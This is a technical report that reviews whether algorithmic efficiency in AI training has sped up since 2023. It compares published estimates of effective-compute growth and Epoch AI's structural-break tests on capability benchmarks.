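# Whether algorithmic progress in AI has accelerated since 2023: the evidence from capability, labour and compute data

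## What algorithmic progress is and what would count as an acceleration

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall in the computation developers need to train a system to a given level of ability. Systems also improve because developers use more computation, and the two causes are hard to separate. The abilities of the best systems have risen quickly since 2023, but it is harder to establish whether algorithms have been improving faster than before.

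A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step until the model predicts its examples well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

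### From training compute to ability

More training compute generally gives a more able model, but with steeply diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of ability. Models built with the same methods therefore lie near a straight line on a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines algorithmic progress as a leftward shift of this line. When somebody finds a better network design or a better way to filter training text, each level of ability on the line takes less compute by some factor, and developers can get more ability from the compute they already have.

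In symbols, the line is

$$C = k \log_{10}(A \times F)$$

where $C$ is a score for ability, $F$ is training compute, and $k$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. $A$ is algorithmic efficiency: the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed score, set to 1 in some reference year. The product $A \times F$ is effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line of this kind to real models, with algorithmic quality as an added constant, which comes to the same thing.

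To use invented numbers, suppose $k$ is 10 points and a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score in the first year. A year later, better methods let it reach the same score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so $A$ has gone from 1 to 4. If the developer also doubles its training compute to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the starting figure. The score rises by 9 points, about 6 from the better methods and 3 from the extra compute.

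Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did the same multiplication for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold. They estimated a 25-fold efficiency gain, based on the decline in compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Together, these give a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, a figure they called speculative.

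$A$ covers everything that raises ability at fixed training compute, so it normally includes better data. Ho counts data filtering as progress for this reason, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, treats compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs. Excluding data from $A$ gives a lower rate of progress for the same models.

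### Pre-training, post-training and reasoning models

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a reward. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first in 2024.

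Many estimates cover only part of this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, deal with pre-training alone and leave out later improvements such as better fine-tuning. They start from a known scaling law for a model's prediction error, or loss:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants; training compute is roughly $6ND$. They then multiply $N$ and $D$ by factors that grow exponentially over time, so a model of fixed size and data behaves as if it had slightly more of both each year. The growth rate of effective compute from algorithms is the sum of the two growth rates. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 18 months, effective compute would double every 9 months. Their formula keeps both growth rates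 constant from 2012 to 2023, so it gives the average pace over that period and cannot show whether the pace changed.

Reasoning models also make $A$ harder to measure. They use a good deal of computation each time they answer, and training compute does not include it. Some of the ability attributed to $A$ may therefore come from the computation used when answering.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

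Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to reach some ability for the first time. Catch-up progress is the later fall in the compute needed to reach that ability again. Frontier progress is the gain in the best ability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

Catch-up progress is much easier to observe. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measures it from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. One of his checks compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and surpassed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

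Measuring progress at the frontier requires a thought experiment. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data but "nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. Nobody has run such an experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the gains they could observe understated the total, because the first system to reach an ability often contains the idea that made it feasible, and no older system exists for comparison. They thought that scaling up DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute.

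Catch-up can speed up without faster progress at the frontier. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute, a 33-fold catch-up gain. Distillation doesn't advance the frontier, because the larger model has to exist first. A faster rate of catch-up since 2023 would therefore be only indirect evidence about progress at the frontier.

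The old and new lines may not be parallel. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Such an innovation is scale-dependent, so $A$ no longer has a single value. Ho pointed out in an earlier note, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), that the direction of comparison also matters. One can ask how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or how much compute the algorithms of 2024 would save in matching those of 2020. The answers agree if the lines are parallel, but if the newer line is steeper, the extra compute for the old algorithms is the larger factor.

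### Three ways of stating a rate

Authors give the speed of progress as a factor per year ($f$), as a halving time for the compute needed, or as a logarithmic growth rate ($g_A$). The conversions are

$$g_A = \ln f, \qquad \text{halving time in months} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{g_A}$$

If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, $g_A$ is 1.10 and the halving time is about 7.6 months. Because $g_A$ is a continuously compounded rate, a value of 1.10 means that efficiency rises by 200% over the year, not 110%. Some authors use base-10 logarithms and report orders of magnitude per year.

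| Factor per year | Halving time (months) | Log rate $g_A$ | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.77 | 1.20 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 4.09 | 1.78 |

"Twice as fast" should mean that $g_A$ doubles. Doubling a pace of 3× a year gives 9× a year and cuts the halving time from 7.6 months to 3.8. A move from 3× to 6× raises $g_A$ by only 63%.

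### A lasting rise in the growth rate

An acceleration of algorithmic progress is a lasting rise in $g_A$. Steady growth at 3× a year keeps $g_A$ constant, so it is not an acceleration, even though efficiency rises by a larger amount each year (from 1 to 3, 9 and then 27). On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, and an acceleration would bend it upwards.

Statisticians call a date at which the parameters of a trend change a structural break. The simplest case has two segments:

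$$\ln A(t) = a + g_1 t \quad \text{before } \tau$$

$$\ln A(t) = a + g_1 t + \delta + (g_2 - g_1)(t - \tau) \quad \text{from } \tau \text{ on}$$

The break comes at date $\tau$. The term $\delta$ is a level shift, a one-off jump after which the old growth rate resumes. The difference $g_2 - g_1$ is a slope change, and progress has accelerated only if this change is positive and lasts.

A one-time jump in efficiency and a sustained rise in its growth rate are easy to confuse over a short period. The table below, again with invented numbers, sets efficiency to 1 at the beginning of 2024. One column shows steady growth of 3× a year plus a single tenfold discovery in mid-2024, and another shows growth of about 9.5× a year throughout.

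| Start of year | Steady 3× | 3× plus one tenfold jump | Steady 9.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 30 | 9.5 |
| 2026 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| 2027 | 27 | 270 | about 850 |
| 2028 | 81 | 810 | 8,100 |

An analyst who compared only the start of 2024 with the start of 2026 would find the same average growth in both series and report that $g_A$ had doubled. By the start of 2028, the two series differ by a factor of ten.

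The arrival of reasoning models could have brought a jump, a steeper trend or both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for both by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. It also tries a line with a single breakpoint, and smooth curves on which growth speeds up without a break at a particular date.

Those fits use capability scores, and a break in the capability trend does not by itself show a break in $g_A$. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If compute growth then slowed to twofold while scores kept rising at the same pace, efficiency would have to be growing 7.5-fold a year. A chart of scores alone would miss this large acceleration. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and credit algorithms with a speed-up that came from compute.

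How large a rise counts as an acceleration is partly a matter of convention. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the thresholds for faster AI progress in some AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is capability progress at twice the rate expected without significant AI contributions, with automation of research as a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's is a substantial acceleration from historical rates, with no figure specified.

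The baseline period matters as much as the size of the reported speed-up. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Self-sustaining acceleration requires more than a lasting rise in $g_A$. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, limits it to progress that keeps raising its own growth rate while human labour and computing power stay fixed. A long hiring boom could raise $g_A$ for years without meeting that condition.

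### Why the answer matters, and how to reach one

Many forecasts of AI use effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* projects effective compute for each year and compares it with an estimate of what a transformative system would require. Suppose such a system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and physical training compute grows fivefold a year. The system would arrive in about 2.6 years if algorithmic progress were 3× a year, and in about 1.8 years if it were 9×. Regulation that uses compute thresholds also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower a threshold as dangerous models come to need less compute, and that such models could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. A change in the rate is also evidence about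 the returns to research, and therefore about whether automated research could speed itself up.

To decide whether algorithmic progress has accelerated since 2023, a reader has to make these judgements, roughly in this order:

1. Which quantity is at issue: frontier or catch-up progress, pre-training alone or all of training, with or without better data.
2. Whether the estimates from before and after 2023 measure that quantity in comparable ways.
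3. Whether capability scores show a slope change as well as any one-off jump.
4. Whether the slope change survives a different starting date, a different benchmark or a longer run of earlier data.
5. How much of a steeper trend remains for algorithms after subtracting growth in compute, including compute spent on answering.
6. Whether more researchers, more experimental compute or AI systems themselves supplied the extra research effort, and whether that supply can continue.

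## Estimates of the yearly rate before and after 2023

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to about 60× a year. The best-known low estimate, 3×, comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and most of the high ones come from newer models. This gap doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up, because the estimates also use different methods, cover different stages of training and measure ability in different ways.

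### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Scher used the more direct of the two main methods for *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as 30 points, and find the first model that reached it.
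2. Go forward in time and keep each later model that reached 30 points with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of training compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line. The slope is the yearly rate at that score.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

In a hypothetical example, three models reach the score at six-month intervals, using 10^25, 4 × 10^24 and 10^24 FLOP. The line falls by a factor of 10 in a year, so the estimated rate is 10× per year. If the first developer had wastefully used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be 30×, even though the two later models were unchanged.

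Scher fitted twelve such lines to models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope corresponds to 16× a year. A mean using weights Scher chose by judgement gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The two figures differ so much because the slopes vary widely. At a score of 45, the line through six models released within seven months of each other gives 30,000× a year. At a score of 50, the line through two models released five weeks apart gives 2×.

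The line at 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. Scher points out that nobody made tenfold algorithmic progress in that week. Without Grok 3, the estimated rate is still about 3,000× a year, so that model's inefficiency is only part of the problem.

Short gaps between models do most of the damage. If a model needs $r$ times less compute than one released $m$ months earlier, a line through the two gives a yearly rate of

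$$r^{12/m}$$

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless analysis would turn this gap into progress of 5^12 a year, or about 244 million-fold. Because the releases were a month apart, the formula raises a difference in compute between two companies to the twelfth power. Had they been a year apart, the same gap would have implied 5× a year. Errors in the compute estimates grow in the same way. If GPT-5 had used four times less compute instead of five, the answer would drop to about 17 million-fold.

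Scher's main analysis leaves out the less certain compute estimates, which excludes this pair. He also tested the lines by redrawing them with one model removed at a time. At a score of 10, where only three models determine the slope, the estimate ranged from 1.15× to about ten million× a year. The estimates from the other lines he could test this way never fell much below 8× a year.

A commenter on the post argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The two then forecast the least compute that any model would use to reach a score of 65 by September 2026. Scher expected it to fall about 20-fold over the year and the commenter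 expected about 13-fold, a small disagreement given their dispute over method. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is also 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The line method gives fairly good evidence that recent catch-up has been faster than 3× a year, but it doesn't establish how much faster.

A comparison over several years depends much less on exact release dates. Anson Ho describes one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects. Other GPT models without reasoning training show how much extra pre-training compute would normally produce such a gain. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is 2–5× a year, or about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over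 the five years. It is a useful check on more extreme estimates, though it uses only one pair of models and one benchmark. It also averages over years before and after 2023, so it cannot show whether the pace changed.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method starts from a formula that links ability, compute and date, and looks for the rate of progress that best fits many models at once. Ho and colleagues add the date to the scaling law for prediction error:

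$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y (t-t_0)} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y (t-t_0)}$$

Here $t$ is the publication date and $t_0$ a reference year. The effective parameters and effective data are

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{(\alpha_y/\alpha)(t-t_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{(\beta_y/\beta)(t-t_0)}$$

Their growth rates at fixed $N$ and $D$ add up to the rate of algorithmic progress:

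$$g_A = \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_y}{\beta}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, and that better methods cut the first error term by about 4% a year and the second by about 7%. Then $g_A$ is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, or 3× a year. If both exponents were 0.05 instead, the same falls in error would mean 9× a year. The estimated effect of time is therefore reliable only if the fit gets the effect of scale right, which is difficult when compute has risen along with the date.

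Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of text. About 231 of these had all the information the formula needs. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. In the first version of the paper, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8× reduction per year (1.8× to 5.3×).

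The version in the NeurIPS proceedings keeps the 8-month halving time but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho attributes the wider interval to updated data, but a change in what the abstract reports also contributed. The original interval of 5 to 14 months came from the preferred formula alone, while 2 to 22 months matches the results pooled across many formulas. The preferred formula now gives a halving time of 6.1 months (3.9× a year), with a 90% interval of 2.1× to 12.4× a year. People who quote "3× a year" usually omit these intervals and the differences between versions and formulas.

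*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces prediction error with the capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its line relating score to training compute is

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms. The first step is to estimate $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. They give an average $k$ of 0.168. With $k$ fixed, each model's score and compute determine its $b$, and among models at the frontier of ability $b$ rises by 0.297 a year. The yearly rate is then

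$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Twelve models from a single company therefore determine how much of the improvement the formula attributes to compute. Estimated progress is 4× a year if the slope is fitted to LLaMA 2 alone and 20× if it is fitted to LLaMA 3.1 alone. The full range is 1× to 50×.

Estimating $k$ instead from every model with known training compute lowers the rate to 2.7×. This is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, so the slope includes the effect of both. Regressing score on compute and date together gives 20× (95% interval 7–40×). The line method gives a median of 10× on the same scores, with results at individual levels of ability ranging from 2× to 400×.

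Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure ability by METR's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They obtain algorithmic progress as a remainder,

$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_F$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $g_F$ is the growth rate of training compute, and $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. They put $\gamma$ at about 0.45, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Round inputs show how the sum works. A horizon that doubles every seven months has a growth rate of 1.19 a year, and compute that grows fourfold a year has a rate of 1.39. The remainder is 1.19/0.454 − 1.39, or about 1.23, which is 3.4× a year. Their own data give 3.5×, with a 95% interval from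 2× to 37×. This estimate includes post-training and covers models from 2019 to 2025, but they advise caution because $\gamma$ comes from only two families.

The last group of estimates concerns the cost of using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running several benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and October 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by 5–10× a year. Because prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3× a year. The rate varied widely with ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31× a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7× for the weakest.

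### The estimates side by side

The table gives yearly factors. Where a source reports a halving time or a logarithmic rate, the figure is a conversion.

| Source | Models | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, prediction error | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, prediction error | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
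| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, slope from model families | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| The same, single regression | Up to 2025 | As above | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| The same, line method | Up to 2025 | As above, catch-up | 10× | 2–400× (across ability levels) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training, ten benchmarks, catch-up | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall view of 20×) |
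| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Pre-training and some post-training, time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Cost of running open-weight models | 3× | – |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess of February 2026 | Recent models | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The newer studies measure mostly, but not only, pre-training progress. They use scores that models achieve after post-training, which reflect some of its benefits, but their compute figures generally cover only pre-training because developers publish little about the rest. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though he names Grok 4 as an exception.

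Ho's 10× estimate is a judgement based on the other studies, with an allowance added for post-training, so it should not count as a further measurement. He says the number might change from day to day.

Several sources give figures of 3× or 4× a year, but these don't confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three: the 8-month halving time, which describes pre-training up to 2023; the 3× figure from falling prices, which describes the cost of running finished models since 2024; and an informal guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three could be right, or any one of them wrong, without affecting the others.

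### Whether 3× and then 10× shows a speed-up

Taken at face value, a move from 3× to 10× a year would slightly more than double $g_A$, from 1.10 to 2.30.

The uncertainty in the two figures makes this doubtful. The conference version's interval for 2012–2023 easily includes 10×, and Ho's interval for recent progress includes 3×. A rough calculation gives about a one-in-four chance that the later rate is no higher than the earlier one. It uses the preferred formula's 3.9× (2.1–12.4×) for the earlier period and Ho's 10× (2–50×) for the later one, and treats both log rates as independent and normally distributed. This calculation understates the uncertainty, because the intervals leave out the differences between the methods.

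Those differences are large. From the same capability scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports 2.7× a year by one method and 20× by another. In log rates, that is a threefold difference, whereas the supposed speed-up is only about twofold. An analyst who used a different method for each period could therefore find an acceleration or a slowdown even if the rate had not changed.

The way ability is measured probably pushes the newer estimates up somewhat. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while most later work uses benchmarks, which developers can train models specifically to do well on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading companies report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For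 comparison, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. The selection of benchmarks may matter more. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to tasks that require software tools, and he notes that almost nobody was training models for such tasks two years earlier. Older models do badly on them, which makes the fall in compute look steeper. He also runs each reasoning model at its highest effort setting, so some of the gain comes from extra compute used in answering.

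Scher's 16–60× is also a rate of catch-up, while the 6× in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tracks the models that set new records for ability. If the frontier is instead defined as the models with the best algorithms for their compute, whether or not they set a record, the estimate is 9×.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because their training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger models they learned from. Including them lowers the estimated rate from 6× to 5× a year. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones and that outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. On this evidence, this difference in method does not explain why his figures are so much higher.

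Post-training is the most important difference, and it could account for the whole gap between 3× and 10×. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improves at 3× a year, but gives no reasoning. If pre-training also improves at 3× a year, no faster than before 2023, the two together give 9×, very close to Ho's best guess.

Whether this counts as an acceleration depends on how quickly post-training was improving in the earlier period. If it contributed almost nothing then, overall progress rose from about 3× to about 9× a year. If it was already contributing, the earlier rate was higher than 3× and the rise was smaller. There is too little public data on post-training compute to tell which is right. Ho is also uncertain about the earlier rate, but thinks progress may have sped up in recent years.

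### What a like-for-like comparison would require

A fair test would use one method to estimate the rate for models released before 2023 and the rate for those released since, with the same measure of ability, the same stages of training and the same rule for distilled models.

Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind for earlier dates, letting the rate of progress change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes. Their data end in 2023, so they could not use that year as a cut-off. The other estimates in the table also don't give separate rates for the years before and after 2023.

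When Scher kept only models released from July 2024 onwards, the median rate was 17× a year, compared with 16× for the whole period, and the weighted mean was 71×, compared with 57×. These results show little sign of a change within his data, but the two samples share many models. He could not extend the comparison further back because the earliest model in his main dataset is GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-4 is the first model in that dataset to reach each of the four lowest scores, although weaker models had probably reached some of them earlier.

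The line method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives yearly rates of 5×, 3×, 400×, 300×, 10×, 40×, 20×, 10×, 2× and 2×, from the lowest level of ability to the highest. Developers generally reached the higher levels later, so the rates should rise with ability if catch-up has become faster, but they don't. This evidence is weak because the ranges of ability overlap, each line is based on 6 to 12 models, and developers have had less time to catch up with the highest levels.

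In the round-number example above, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues gave 3.4× a year for a seven-month doubling time. If the doubling time shortened to four months while compute growth and $\gamma$ stayed the same, the growth rate of the horizon would rise to 2.08, and the remainder would be 2.08/0.454 − 1.39, or about 3.19, which is 24× a year. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, but a faster rise in capability can imply a very large acceleration in algorithmic progress when everything else is held fixed. The true figure would be lower if longer reasoning at the time of answering produced part of the rise, or if $\gamma$ is higher for newer models. A real test would also need the training compute of models from before and after 2023, which developers often keep secret.

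## Tests for a break in AI capability series

Because developers seldom publish training compute, analysts who want to know whether AI progress has sped up tend to look for a structural break in benchmark scores and deal with compute afterwards. If ability follows the line $C = k \log_{10}(A \times F)$, its growth over time is

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{k}{\ln 10}\,(g_A + g_F)$$

where $g_F$ is the growth rate of training compute. A lasting rise in this slope shows that effective compute has started to grow faster, as long as $k$ hasn't changed. It can't separate $g_A$ from $g_F$, or from the effects of longer reasoning and of training aimed at the benchmarks.

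The test needs a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line. Percentage scores on one benchmark are unsuitable because they flatten out as models approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't build a trend into the scores.

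Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The units are arbitrary, because Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A pace of 15 points a year therefore means little by itself, but a change from 8 to 15 points a year means that progress has nearly doubled in speed, provided the scale is linear in practice. If the statistical model stretches the upper end, steady progress will look like an acceleration.

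### Four measures and eight curves

The broadest test so far is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers four measures of ability:

- the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to take the series back to March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena;
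- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch built the last two with item response theory, a method that also underlies many educational tests. Each model has an ability $\theta$, and each question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which sets how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of a correct answer is

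$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

On a question with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 50%, 73% and 88% of answering correctly. On a harder question with $b = 2$, the same models have chances of 12%, 27% and 50%. The abilities and difficulties are estimated together from the actual results. For WeirdML, Epoch also allowed for lucky guesses and for questions on which full marks are impossible.

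Epoch prepared each series in four ways. The default version keeps only models that beat every earlier release. A second version keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two are daily series. One holds the best score flat until the next record, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

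Epoch then fitted eight curves to each series:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $y = a + bt$ | Constant throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning and other models, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | Changes once, if the data support a break |
| Log-augmented linear | $y = a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises very gradually |
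| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, $p > 1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can nearly always get closer to the points that determine it, whether or not it describes the real trend. Epoch therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted later models. The technique is called expanding-window cross-validation:

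1. Fit a curve to the data up to a cut-off date. For the ECI, the earliest cut-off was June 2024.
2. Use the curve to predict the scores that came later, and record the errors.
3. Add the next observation to the data and repeat.
4. Average the errors and compare the curves.

Epoch calculated forecast errors for the next observation and for the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to use the six-month error as the main measure, because a longer horizon would have left too little data.

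A simplified example shows how a straight line can fail this test. In the ECI scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 is at 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at 130. A line through these two points rises 3 points a year and predicts 131.5 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that month, scored 142.7, about 11 points above the line.

Cross-validation doesn't remove all the benefit of hindsight. Epoch fitted a separate line to reasoning models because it knew by 2026 that they had mattered. Nobody could have drawn that line in June 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. The success of the reasoning split is better evidence that the trend changed than that the change was predictable.

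Epoch also checked whether the top-ranked curve's position depended on a few models. It left out one release at a time, or one continuous tenth of a daily series, and ranked the curves again. Epoch added any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials to a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 releases, a curve would need to beat it in only one trial. Epoch calls the technique approximate and doesn't present it as a formal statistical test.

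### Acceleration in three series out of four

The ECI, the METR series and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These broad conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

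Several other accelerating curves also did well on each series separately, so Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. The reasoning split implies one change of pace followed by steady growth, whereas the exponential curve implies growth that never stops speeding up. The boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurred, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and the computation used in answering over the same few months.

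In the September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. That is a jump of about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace. If the slower line is extended to June 2026, the gap is about 18 points. Most of that gap comes from the steeper slope, so a single jump can't explain the pattern.

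WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this could be because developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at the test's setting, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. If so, the faster progress elsewhere is partly specific to the tasks that developers have trained for.

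The WeirdML result is weak evidence, though, because the series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models. As an invented example, suppose that year has six evenly spaced records that scatter around the true line by about 2 points. An estimated slope of 8 points a year would then have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 15. A later slope of 15 would be hard to distinguish from the earlier one, so a near doubling could go unnoticed in a series this short.

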